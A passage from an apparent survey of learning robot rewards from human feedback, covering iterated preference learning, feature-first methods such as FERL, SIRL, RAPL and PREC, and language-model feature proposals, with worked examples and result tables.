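Advocates of joint learning reply that if optimisation leads the policy into unfamiliar behaviour, the robot can ask the owner about it. In the mug example, suppose the robot tries the lift-only plan (0, 4) and the owner picks (1, 1) over it. The learned reward gave that choice a probability of only 27%, so the error is large. A gradient step of size 0.2 raises the weight on distance from 0.50 to 0.65 and lowers the weight on height from 0.50 to 0.06. The path at (1, 1) now scores 0.71 and the lift-only plan 0.25.

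That answer corrected the ranking of the two paths, but the weight on height is still positive. If the arm could lift the mug 12 units, that plan would score 0.74 and rank first again. The owner would then have to answer another question, and in general the questions must continue for as long as the policy keeps producing new behaviour.

Theory broadly supports the idea. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons can compete with a target policy if the data cover that policy. In the mug example, the data don't cover the best plan, which is to move only sideways. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) argues that policies produced during training should cover the best policy's behaviour much better than a fixed dataset does. That argument applies to typical cases, and a policy that keeps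 spinning the arm may not be typical.

The endless Pong volleys led Christiano and colleagues to conclude that people should keep giving feedback while the policy trains. In their main experiments, people answered questions often at first and then less and less often, so that the reward was useful from the beginning but could still adapt to new behaviour.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the remedy on small language models, with a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the current policy's answers, trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. After one round, the true score became negative when they optimised for long enough. After four rounds it stayed positive, though the gains levelled off after about three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.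 The best procedure trained each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original state. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from earlier over-optimisation.

Tien and colleagues also tried the remedy, with a worse result. They started with a reward learned from the recorded trajectories and a policy trained on that reward. In each round, they collected 10 new trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with all the recorded ones, and trained the reward and the policy further. After 50 rounds, the reward's test error was very low, but the policy still performed poorly.

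This is a serious problem for the claim that new feedback will expose the error, because the added comparisons were of the right kind. They set the policy's own bad behaviour against recorded behaviour, some of it good. But every round of the experiment, which the authors call preliminary, continued from the old reward and policy. Wolf and colleagues found that continuing from an over-optimised policy works badly, so restarting might have helped here too, though nobody has shown that it would. Another worry, for a task like Itch Scratching, is that a comparison can mark a motion as bad without making it any easier for the network to compute what a scratch is.

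Changing the policy's incentives did not remove the need for new feedback. Tien and colleagues also added a penalty for straying from the situations in the training data. They used a second network, trained in advance, to estimate this penalty. The policy exploited errors in the penalty as well, and performance got worse.

An easier option is to choose better questions about the behaviour already recorded. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid-world tasks for this purpose in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*. They call the mistake in the mug example "reward confusion". In some of their tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples until the agent stands still. In the recorded runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. But a reward for calm water would reward the agent for stopping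 anywhere.

The method, IMPEC, keeps a ranked list of recorded runs. It selects the new run whose place in the list would give the most information about the reward, and requests comparisons until it finds that place. It then infers further comparisons from the ranking. For example, if the new run beats the third on the list, it must also beat the fourth. The table gives the average true return over five training runs and the p-value for the improvement.

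| Task | Standard preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
| Go to Door | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |

The averages mostly reflect how often a reward relied on the wrong feature. In a separate test with 25 runs, 2 of IMPEC's policies failed, compared with 6 for standard preference learning, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Choosing informative questions without building the ranked list also led to 6 failures. Christiano and colleagues similarly asked about clips on which several reward networks disagreed, and in some tasks this gave worse results than asking at random.

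Standard preference learning became as consistent as IMPEC when it had 1,500 comparisons. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, but they count only IMPEC's first 150 comparisons. IMPEC used another 150 answers to sort its list, so standard preference learning needed five times as many answers. The extra comparisons could help because some of the recorded runs separated the two features. At most 10% of the runs had low returns, and when such runs are scarce, a random sample of questions can easily miss the informative ones. In the mug example, there are no informative comparisons to find.

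## Does teaching named features first produce better rewards?

Instead of relying on comparisons, an owner who knows that the laptop matters can first teach the robot what "close to the laptop" means and later show it how much closeness matters. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for this, FERL, for a robot that lacks one feature. The 2022 article by Bobu and colleagues extends FERL to rewards that a person builds from scratch, one feature at a time.

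### How FERL works

To teach closeness to the laptop, the owner holds the arm directly above it, where closeness is greatest, and moves the arm away until the distance seems safe. The recorded movement is a feature trace, a sequence of states along which the feature's value should only fall. A good set of traces starts at several heights and leads away from the laptop in several directions. The owner never has to give the feature a number. People are bad at assigning such numbers, and the robot would need very many of them.

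A trace of 31 states, the average in the 2022 experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 pairs in which the earlier state should have the higher value, so ten traces give 4,650 pairs. These figures overstate the information, because the 30 pairs of neighbouring states in each trace already imply the other 435. Each trace gives one ranking of 31 states, which is still a lot to learn from a single movement of the arm.

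A small neural network φ learns to reproduce the ranking. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with feature values in place of rewards, to predict P(s above s′), the probability that state s has a higher value than state s′. The ordering loss is the sum of −log P over all the ordered pairs. On its own, it leaves the traces unconnected. Suppose the network gives the states in one trace the values 5, 4 and 3, and those in another trace 2, 1 and 0. Both traces are in perfect order, but the start of the second one, directly above the laptop, has a lower value than the end of the first, a safe distance away. FERL therefore adds an equivalence loss for every pair of starting points and every pair of end points:

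−log P(s above s′) − log P(s′ above s).

This loss is smallest, at 1.39, when the two values are equal and rises to 2.25 when they differ by 2. Ten traces give only 90 such pairs, so Bobu and colleagues repeated each pair five times and multiplied the equivalence loss by 10. If a trace has to begin or end partway through the feature's range, the owner can specify a percentage.

Once the robot has its features, it freezes them and fits a weighted sum. With demonstrations, each update is

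new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals in the demonstrations − feature totals in the robot's own paths),

where α is the step size and both totals are averages. If the owner's paths contain less closeness to the laptop than the robot's, the weight on closeness falls. The robot then plans new paths and repeats the update. It has only one number to learn per feature, so a few demonstrations may be enough.

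If the robot lacks just one feature, a push can replace the demonstrations. The robot estimates how the push would have changed the rest of its path, then adjusts the weight of the feature that changes most, which is the new feature just after a lesson.

### How good the learned features were

Bobu and colleagues first tested the features by themselves, on a real seven-joint robot arm. They measured the error at 10,000 states sampled from everywhere the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. The network learned height above the table and closeness to the laptop well from only four traces each. For a more complex feature, which was high above either of two objects and somewhat high between them, it learned only the rough shape. It learned the finer structure when given just the nine coordinates that feature depends on.

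Spurious correlations also caused problems in the feature stage. The positions of the arm's joints vary together with the orientation of its hand, and the researchers found it surprisingly difficult to train on both. In the main experiments, they gave the network only positions or only orientations. When it received both, quality dropped significantly for two features, closeness to a person and closeness to a laptop in locations not used during training.

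The researchers also tried an automatic rule for choosing between positions and orientations as inputs. It briefly trained one network on each, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. The rule chose correctly about 85% of the time, but a wrong choice made the feature worse. Teaching a feature separately doesn't guarantee that the robot learns the right one. In the main experiments, the researchers' knowledge of which inputs mattered reduced this risk somewhat.

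### Comparison with joint learning

For the joint method, Bobu and colleagues used maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network that learned a reward directly from 27 position coordinates. They tested both methods on three tasks, whose true rewards depended on one, two or three equally weighted features. Someone familiar with the algorithm supplied all the human input. The state counts below are based on averages of 31 states per trace and 64 per demonstration.

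| | One feature | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward depends on | Height above the table | Height, closeness to the laptop | Height, closeness to the laptop, closeness to a person |
| Largest FERL budget | 10 traces, 1 demonstration (about 370 states) | 20 traces, 2 demonstrations (about 750) | 30 traces, 3 demonstrations (about 1,120) |
| Largest joint budget | 10 demonstrations (640 states) | 20 demonstrations (1,280) | 30 demonstrations (1,920) |
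| Reward error | Joint learning caught up with enough data | FERL lower | FERL lower |
| Behaviour | About equal | FERL better | FERL better |

The baseline had more data, and the researchers collected it carefully, varying the starting points and goals and recording demonstrations that focused on individual features as well as combinations. The joint network still learned only roughly where the laptop and the person were, and it traded the features off badly.

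To measure reward error, the researchers scaled each reward to run from 0 to 1 and compared it with the true reward at the 10,000 test states. FERL had a clear advantage (p < 0.0001 across the three tasks). To measure behaviour, they planned paths between 100 random pairs of starting points and goals, and scored those paths with the true reward. The evidence for better behaviour is weaker, because the difference wasn't significant across all three tasks, only when they repeated the analysis without the one-feature task. They report p = 0.0097 for the second analysis, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.017.

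The results were stronger when the robot lacked only one feature. In this case, both methods started with two ready-made features, one of which (the cup's orientation) was irrelevant. FERL's reward error was lower at every amount of data, up to 10 traces for FERL and 10 demonstrations for joint training, and its paths were significantly better (p = 0.0001). The jointly trained reward did not improve steadily with more demonstrations, and its quality depended heavily on which ones it received. Bobu and colleagues accept that even more data might remove this weakness, though it would require more work from the person.

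### Features taught by novices

An expert knows what makes a trace informative, so Bobu and colleagues tested whether non-experts could teach features too. They recruited 12 people with technical backgrounds who were unfamiliar with FERL. Because of the pandemic, the participants worked online and dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. They received a video, a manual and a ten-minute practice session, then gave ten traces each for height above the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person.

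The features participants taught were much closer to the true ones than those of untrained networks. The participants' features didn't differ significantly from features that experts had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096), though a study with 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Several participants said they knew which traces to give but found it frustrating to produce them with a mouse. Participants who taught better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result.

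The researchers then built rewards from these features. When only one feature was missing and the rest were exact, FERL with a novice's feature still had a clearly lower reward error than joint learning (p < 0.0001). When the whole reward was built from novice features, FERL had no reliable advantage. One likely reason is that the errors in all the features combine, and demonstrations can't correct them because the features are frozen.

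Bobu and colleagues advise caution about the second result, because the joint method had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the physical arm. They expect FERL to do better when people can guide a real arm. Their caveat is reasonable, but an expert also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set FERL's weights, so no novice taught a complete reward with either method. The researchers told the participants which features to teach, whereas people who want a robot to behave differently would have to work out for themselves which feature it lacks.

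### What explains FERL's advantage?

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because FERL also received a different kind of human input and fitted a simpler reward. The joint method trained a network with two layers of 128 units, whereas FERL fitted at most three weights in its second stage.

Bobu and colleagues give three reasons why traces might help, and these largely concern the type of input. First, traces teach what matters separately from how to trade it off. Second, they cover states that a good demonstration would avoid, such as those directly above the laptop. Third, they rank the states along a path, while a demonstration is evidence only about the path's total reward. The second and third reasons would also apply to a network trained on traces and demonstrations at the same time, but Bobu and colleagues did not test such a network.

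The way reward error was measured may have inflated the apparent advantage of teaching features first. The test states were sampled from everywhere the arm can reach, including many regions that traces cover and demonstrations mostly avoid. Errors there matter, because a robot that optimises its reward may end up in those regions. But this sampling could partly explain why the results for behaviour were weaker than those for reward error.

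In an extra experiment, the researchers fitted linear rewards to between one and ten features from frozen, randomly initialised networks. These rewards did consistently worse than the deep joint network. This suggests that a simple reward needs good features, though the experiment leaves open whether those features have to be learned before the reward.

### Features from language

Feature traces require a person to move a robot around for every feature. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model for part of this work. The system lists the objects in a scene, asks GPT-4 which ones matter for a task such as "bring me a fruit", and produces an image that shows only those. A policy then learns from demonstrations to act on the simplified image. This is imitation learning, so the system never infers a reward, but it still chooses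 features before learning the task.

The researchers tested the system on 13 simulated tasks with 10 to 50 demonstrations each. Policies that used the simplified images succeeded more often than ordinary imitation learning at every number of demonstrations. Eighteen people also chose the relevant features, once from scratch and once by correcting GPT-4's suggestions. Policies built on hand-chosen features did about as well as those built on GPT-4's, but choosing by hand took significantly longer.

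In another test, the objects changed colour or an irrelevant object appeared. The policies that used the simplified images performed better than ordinary imitation learning, even when they also received the original image. So a language model's choice of relevant objects helped even when the irrelevant ones remained visible. The conditions were favourable, however, because the simulator identified every object perfectly. On a real robot, most of the failures came from errors in describing the objects.

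A robot that knows the laptop matters may still not know to measure the distance between the laptop and the mug. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) had a language model write code for such measurements. Their method, ALGAE, begins with the best path under the robot's current reward, which might go straight over the laptop while the owner's demonstration goes around it. GPT-4o receives both paths and a description of the task, and suggests one feature that explains the difference. It then writes code to compute the feature, maximum-entropy IRL refits the weights, and the robot plans again.

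The table gives results for a simulated arm carrying a mug, after the relevant object had moved. Scores for the robot's path range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best.

| What the owner cares about | ALGAE | Features from the task description only | Features and weights from the language model | Reward learned from the full state | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
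| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Keeping the mug upright | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Distance from a person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The reward learned from the full state was hardly better than a random path, but this is weak evidence against joint learning because the baseline may have been linear. The paper describes only linear rewards, and a linear reward cannot compute a distance from raw coordinates. A deep network could at least have represented the right reward.

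The second column of scores is closer to strict feature-first learning, because the language model proposed all the features before it saw any behaviour. It tended to propose many irrelevant ones. ALGAE did much better on the laptop task by comparing the demonstration with the robot's own attempt and adding one feature at a time. This supports using named features, but also suggests that evidence about the task can help choose them. However, ALGAE only tied with the language model's own reward on distance from a person, and when the goal moved instead of the object, it scored 0.66 against 0.67.

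The simulations also used the true features, which would be unavailable in practice, to determine when ALGAE's path was close enough to the demonstration to stop adding features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a person could make that judgement instead. They also note that the method works only where the language model's assumptions match what the person wants.

Other methods use a language model's knowledge without a separate feature stage. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a language model reads an instruction and marks each part of the robot's state as relevant or irrelevant. A penalty then discourages the reward network from responding to the irrelevant parts while it learns from demonstrations. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes and revises entire reward programs until they explain an expert's behaviour. People can read the resulting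 code, and *GRACE* reports accurate rewards for simulated robots, grid worlds and phone apps. A reward can therefore have features that people can inspect even if the system found both together.

### From objectives to a reward

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) sets out a feature-first process that begins with a plain description of the task. The designer lists objectives and keeps asking why each one matters. For a car, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both lead to "minimise time". The designer then finds a measurable quantity, called an outcome variable, for each basic objective, in this case the trip's duration in seconds.

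The next step shortens the list using a diagram of which variables cause which. A variable is covered if it is on the final list or if all its direct causes are covered. Suppose the direct causes of a spill on the keyboard are the mug's closeness to the laptop and its tilt. Measuring them takes 2 and 3 units of resources, while detecting the spill itself takes 10. The list that needs the fewest resources contains closeness and tilt, for a total of 5. Shi and Knox show that a standard network-flow algorithm finds such a list in general, but the result depends on the diagram. If the designer forgot that sudden jolts also cause spills, the reward would not account for jolts, whereas detecting spills directly would have captured their effect.

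The last step fits a linear reward to preference comparisons. With two features whose weights are both positive, only the ratio between the weights matters, so the unknown is an angle between 0° and 90°. Each answer can rule out half of the remaining angles, so seven answers can narrow the range to 0.7°. With n features, the number of questions grows as n log κ, where κ is n times the width of the initial weight range divided by the error the designer will accept.

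Because the features have names, the designer can make up the options to compare instead of choosing from recorded behaviour. The designer could then ask about positions that no recorded path contains, which could resolve the ambiguity between the mug's horizontal distance and its height.

The limit on the number of questions assumes that every answer is correct, and a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. Each question compares two options that are equally good under the current estimate of the weights, so as the estimate improves, the options become nearly equal for the owner too. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people then answer almost at random. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how well the process would work with real people.

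## Can a shared feature space be learned without naming the features?

Feature traces, language-model suggestions and lists of objectives all handle features one at a time, so someone has to single out each feature before the robot can learn it. People can't always do this. An owner may feel that two ways of carrying a mug are much the same without being able to list what they have in common. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, proposed using judgements of this kind to teach a robot a whole set of features at once. (SIRL stands for Similarity-based Implicit Representation Learning.)

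The aim was to learn features that would support many different rewards. For example, someone may want a full mug of coffee kept well away from their laptop, but an espresso cup placed close to it to leave the rest of the table free. Both rewards depend on distance from the laptop, though in opposite directions.

### How SIRL works

A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most similar, without being asked which is best. The question is relative because people find comparing trajectories easier than rating their similarity with a number.

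A network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers (six in the experiments). The distance d(A, B) between two trajectories is the sum of the squared differences between their lists. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the triplet loss is

L(A, B, C) = max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0).

The loss L(A, B, C) is zero once A is closer to B than to C by at least the margin α. SIRL adds L(B, A, C), which is zero once B is closer to A than to C by at least the same margin.

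Suppose φ gives only two numbers. One is the mug's distance from the laptop times a scale u, and the other is the height of the arm's elbow times a scale v. Both measurements are in units of 10 cm, and u and v both start at 1.

| Path | Distance from laptop | Elbow height |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 cm | 20 cm |
| B | 30 cm | 60 cm |
| C | 0 cm | 20 cm |

The owner pairs A with B, because both keep the mug clear of the laptop. The robot's features place A closer to C, because the arm's posture is the same. With α = 1, the loss starting from A is 16 − 9 + 1 = 8. Starting from B it is zero, because B is already much further from C than from A. Written in terms of the scales, the loss is 16v² − 9u² + 1, so its gradient is 32 for v and −18 for u. One step of size 0.01 has this effect:

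| | u (distance) | v (elbow) | d(A, B) | d(A, C) | d(B, C) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.00 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 8.0 |
| After | 1.18 | 0.68 | 7.4 | 12.5 | 19.9 | 0.0 |

The answer made the features less sensitive to something the owner doesn't care about. The network would learn this less directly from preference comparisons. The owner would choose between A and B at random, and the network would need many such choices to learn that the elbow is irrelevant.

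One triplet doesn't remove the elbow from the representation, though. The loss is now zero, so more training on this triplet won't change the representation. If C had passed 20 cm from the laptop instead of straight over it, the owner would still have paired A with B, and the loss would still be 7.0. The robot needs many triplets, including some in which the relevant difference is small.

After training φ, SIRL freezes it and trains a new reward network on top for each person or task, using ordinary preference comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model.

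Self-supervised vision methods use triplets like these but generate them with a designer's rule, for instance by altering an image and treating both versions as similar. The resulting features reflect visual similarity, so in the example they might well put A next to C.

### Tests with simulated people

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL in two simulations. In the easier one, a robot crosses a 5 × 5 grid that contains a laptop and two obstacles. The true features are its distances from the three objects and the angle at which it holds a cup. In the harder one, a seven-jointed arm moves over a table. The true features are its height above the table, uprightness, horizontal distance from a laptop and closeness to a person. The network received only raw trajectories, without these features. Each trajectory had 19 numbers for the grid and 2,037 for the arm.

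A program answered each similarity query in place of a person by calculating the four true features and picking the closest pair. The methods that learned from people each received the same number of queries, which ranged from 100 to 1,000.

| Representation | What it learned from, with a budget of 1,000 queries |
|---|---|
| SIRL | 1,000 similarity queries |
| One person's preferences | 1,000 comparisons by someone who weighs all four features equally |
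| Ten people's preferences | 100 comparisons from each |
| Fifty people's preferences | 20 comparisons from each |
| Reconstruction | Trajectories only, through an autoencoder |
| Random | Nothing |

The multi-person versions trained a separate reward for each person on top of shared early layers. The idea is that layers serving many rewards should contain the features any of those people care about.

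To measure how well each representation recovered the true features, the researchers froze it and fitted a linear layer to predict them, much as the matrix F does in the definition of ψ. They also used each representation to learn rewards for 20 new simulated people, with 10 to 190 comparisons per person, and measured how well these rewards predicted further comparisons. In this second test, they froze SIRL's features but let the other representations keep changing, because each method worked best that way. Starting from the random representation therefore amounted to learning features and rewards together from scratch on the new person's comparisons.

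With 1,000 queries, SIRL beat every baseline on both measures and in both simulations. On the grid, 100 queries were enough to learn good rewards, but on the arm the resulting rewards performed at a random level because SIRL had barely learned anything before its features were frozen. Pretraining with an autoencoder raised SIRL only to the level of the autoencoder alone. With larger budgets, this extra step still helped on the grid but made SIRL worse on the arm.

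Pre-training on preferences did surprisingly badly, often worse than using a random representation. On the grid, features were harder to recover from a network trained on fifty people's preferences than from an untrained one, and training on ten people gave better features than training on either one or fifty. Spreading a fixed budget over more people covers more rewards but leaves less information about each. On the arm, adding people did not consistently help. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the preference-trained networks learned features that were merely correlated with the training answers, and that this can be worse than no pre-training.

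Learning features before the final reward therefore gave no reliable advantage when the data came from other people's preferences. SIRL's advantage seems to come from asking people about similarity. A person who doesn't care about tilt gives no useful information about it in a preference comparison, but may still notice it when judging similarity.

The simulations favoured SIRL in some respects. The program never made a mistake and judged similarity using exactly the four features that later determined the test rewards. Equal numbers of queries also don't provide equal information, because a similarity answer selects one of three pairs and can convey up to 1.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a preference between two trajectories. Answering a similarity query requires the person to watch three trajectories instead of two.

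### Ten human users

Bobu and colleagues then recruited 10 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. The simulated arm now had only two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers used all 1,000 answers to learn one shared representation. Each person then received a scenario, such as smoke in the kitchen that requires the robot to stay high above the table, and answered 100 preference comparisons based on it. The researchers trained a separate reward for each person on 70 of that person's comparisons and tested it on the other 30.

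Feature recovery was about twice as good as with a random representation (p < 0.0001). Preference accuracy was also higher (p = 0.025), but the gain was much smaller than in the simulations. To test whether the features would work for someone new, the researchers left out each person in turn, trained the representation on the other nine people's similarity answers and fitted a reward for the person left out. Accuracy was almost the same as before, and still better than with the random representation (p = 0.043).

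The only baseline was the random representation, which was given nothing comparable to the 1,000 similarity answers. The study therefore shows that these answers contained useful information, but not that they are more useful than a similar number of preferences. It also did not test whether similarity judgements can uncover unnamed features, because the researchers had told the participants which two features mattered. The authors say they had "almost 'engineered'" the participants' internal representation.

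Some participants struggled to weigh the two features against each other when judging similarity. Suppose one path is high above the table and far from the laptop, another is low and far, and a third is high and near. Someone who worries about the laptop will probably group the two paths far from it, while someone who worries about breaking the mug in a fall may group the two high ones. Answers depend partly on a person's priorities, so similarity queries aren't entirely neutral between rewards. If everyone who trained the robot worried about laptops, the triplet loss would make the representation less sensitive to height, and a later user who cared about height would be worse off.

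SIRL did slightly better for the six people whose scenarios involved both features, which Bobu and colleagues take as a hint that the representation had mixed the two. Some participants also found that their judgements changed when they rotated the view of the arm.

### Teaching a vision network with preferences

SIRL's inputs were positions and angles, but many robots have to work from camera images. *What Matters to You?* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used human feedback to adapt a vision network. In its method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), people rank three videos by preference.

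RAPL starts with a network that has already learned to recognise objects in photographs. It replaces the last layer with one that outputs 32 numbers per video frame, and trains only that layer. If a person ranks video i above j and j above k, RAPL takes this to mean that j is more similar to i than k is. It models the probability of this as

exp(−d(i, j)) / (exp(−d(i, j)) + exp(−d(i, k))),

where d is the distance between two videos. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of rewards.

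To calculate d, RAPL uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one video to the frames of another. Suppose that two videos have two frames each, and every frame carries half of its video's weight. The robot's first frame is 0.1 away from the expert's first frame and 0.9 from the expert's second. The robot's second frame is 0.8 and 0.3 away from them. Matching the frames in order costs 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, while matching them crosswise costs 0.85, so the distance is 0.20. (In practice, RAPL uses a slightly smoothed version that is faster to compute.)

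After training, RAPL freezes the features and uses the same matching to compute a reward. Each frame's reward is minus its share of the cost, so the robot in the example gets −0.05 and −0.15. The robot needs videos of good behaviour to match instead of a trained reward head, and the researchers supplied 10 expert demonstrations in simulation. The matching ignores the order of the frames, so playing the robot's video backwards would give the same total. The reward can therefore capture only what is visible in individual frames.

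In the main simulated task, a Franka robot arm had to push two objects to a goal together instead of one at a time. In a cluttered version, it had to push rectangular blocks together and leave the cubes alone, whatever their colours. A program ranked the videos within each of 150 sets of three by their true reward. The researchers compared RAPL with a network that predicted rewards directly from the same rankings, and with encoders that received no preference feedback but used the same matching method. The table gives the rank correlation between each learned reward and the true one, averaged over 100 videos. In the last row, a different arm performed the task.

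| Task | RAPL | Direct reward learning | Best of four encoders without preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping, Franka arm | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Grouping with clutter, Franka arm | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grouping, Kuka arm | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The differences in behaviour were larger. Policies trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time at grouping and 65% with clutter, roughly as often as policies trained on the true reward. None of the alternatives succeeded much more than 10% of the time. RAPL also still worked with fewer rankings, succeeding about 65% of the time with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Direct reward learning improved only slightly when the number of rankings rose to 300.

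For the test on the Kuka arm, all the rankings were of Franka videos. RAPL's reward still trained the Kuka about as well as the true reward did, while the alternatives had almost no success. In a simpler two-dimensional environment, the researchers learned a reward from videos of a short stick pushing objects, then used it to train a longer stick. The success rate rose from about 60% to 80%, because the longer stick is better at keeping objects together. Heat maps of the vision networks suggest that the reward transferred because RAPL's features responded mainly to the objects and the goal. The directly trained features also responded to the robot's arm and the background.

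These experiments don't separate the effect of the features from that of the matching reward. RAPL had 10 expert demonstrations to match, which the direct method didn't use. Demonstrations and matching were not enough by themselves, since the encoders without preference feedback had both and failed. But Tian and colleagues didn't fit an ordinary reward head to RAPL's features, or apply the matching method to the features from direct reward learning. The direct baseline was also only partly joint learning, because its vision network was pre-trained and only the last layer could change.

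In a follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) used real people's rankings and a real robot. They began with a policy trained on 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing each task. They trained RAPL on 20 human rankings of the policy's behaviour and used the resulting reward to generate 200 more rankings automatically. They then adjusted the policy with direct preference optimization, which trains directly on rankings without reinforcement learning. The scores below are the proportion of 15 test situations in which the user judged the behaviour good.

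| Task | Original policy | RAPL, 20 rankings | Direct reward learning, 20 rankings | Direct reward learning, 60 rankings | 100 human rankings, no learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place a fork in a bowl | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Pick up a bag of chips by its edge | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

With the same 20 rankings, RAPL did much better than direct reward learning on all three tasks. With 60 rankings, direct learning came close to RAPL on the cup and the fork, where a gap of 0.1 amounts to one or two of the 15 situations. Needing fewer rankings matters because collecting 200 for one task took the researchers about a day.

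### Are features taught by preferences really separate from the reward?

RAPL trains its features first and then freezes them, so its timing makes it a feature-first method. But its human input is preferences, the same data that joint learning uses. SIRL also uses triplets, but it has people judge which behaviours are alike, while RAPL infers similarity from which behaviours people judge to be better.

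This difference affects what the network has to learn. An encoder could reduce each video to a single number, the person's reward. If three videos have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, the middle one is 2 away from the best and the worst is 4 away, as RAPL's objective requires. The same holds for every possible ranking. The rankings therefore can't be used to distinguish an encoder that has learned a rich set of features from one that has learned only the reward.

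Suppose two videos both have a reward of 3, one because the mug passed near the laptop and the other because the arm took too long. RAPL's rankings don't train the encoder to distinguish them. That doesn't matter for the person who supplied the rankings, but the encoder would need the distinction to serve a housemate who cares only about speed. With SIRL, someone could say that the two videos are different even though they are equally bad.

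RAPL's tests changed the robot's body while keeping the preference the same, so they don't show whether its features would support a different preference. The SIRL simulations did test features learned from one person's preferences on new people, and those features often did worse than random ones. These results are compatible, because features learned from preferences may work well for the same preference, even on a new robot, without being useful for other people's preferences. The methods also differ in other ways, particularly in RAPL's use of a pre-trained vision network.

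### One encoder for a whole population

Another option is to learn the shared features without asking people anything. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* with a method called PREC (Preference-based Reward Clustering). PREC pools the recorded behaviour that all users have labelled, but at first it ignores the labels and trains an encoder to predict how the robot's state will change after each action. It then freezes the encoder and fits a small number of reward decoders on top, one for each group of users with similar preferences.

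Users label single clips as good or bad. PREC finds the groups by alternating between two steps. It first assigns each user to the group whose decoder gives that user's labels the highest probability. Suppose a user has labelled three clips, and one group's decoder gave those labels probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, while another's gave them 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5. The products are 0.504 and 0.12, so if the groups are equally common, there is an 81% chance that the user belongs to the first. PREC then retrains each decoder on its group's labels. It also includes labels from users outside the group, with a weight of 0.05, which keeps the decoder from overfitting when its group is very small.

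Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated walking and running robots. They used 30 scripted users, who gave different weights to three qualities of movement, such as stable posture and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. The closest test of joint learning replaced the pre-trained encoder with an ordinary neural network. Kim and colleagues don't explain how they trained this network, but it presumably learned from the labels along with the decoders. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the resulting policies satisfied the users, averaged over versions with two, three and five groups.

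| Robot | All users, ordinary encoder | All users, pre-trained encoder | Least satisfied 30%, ordinary encoder | Least satisfied 30%, pre-trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.784 | 0.798 | 0.545 | 0.574 |
| Ant | 0.417 | 0.468 | 0.141 | 0.165 |
| Hopper | 0.643 | 0.766 | 0.510 | 0.585 |
| Walker2d | 0.512 | 0.577 | 0.425 | 0.481 |

The pre-trained encoder did better every time, but the gain ranged from negligible on HalfCheetah to substantial on Hopper. Ignoring the labels also prevents users' mistakes from distorting the features. In the main experiments, PREC generally kept its lead over other multi-user methods when Kim and colleagues altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

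This success contrasts with the autoencoder's poor results on the SIRL arm, and the task may explain some of the difference. The scripted users judged how the robots moved, so an encoder trained to predict movement was likely to retain what they cared about. Predicting how an arm moves does not require the colour of a mug, so the encoder could discard that colour even if users cared about it. A population's recorded behaviour can reveal which features help predict what happens next, but not which of them people value.

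Kim and colleagues also compared PREC with separate reward models for each user, which shared no preference data. On Hopper, PREC was far ahead when each user had labelled between 10 and 50 clips. The separate models improved steadily with more labels and had the highest average satisfaction at 500 labels per user. The two methods differ in how much data users share as well as in how the features are learned, so the comparison can't show how much of PREC's early lead came from the frozen encoder.

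## When does feature-first learning need less human feedback?

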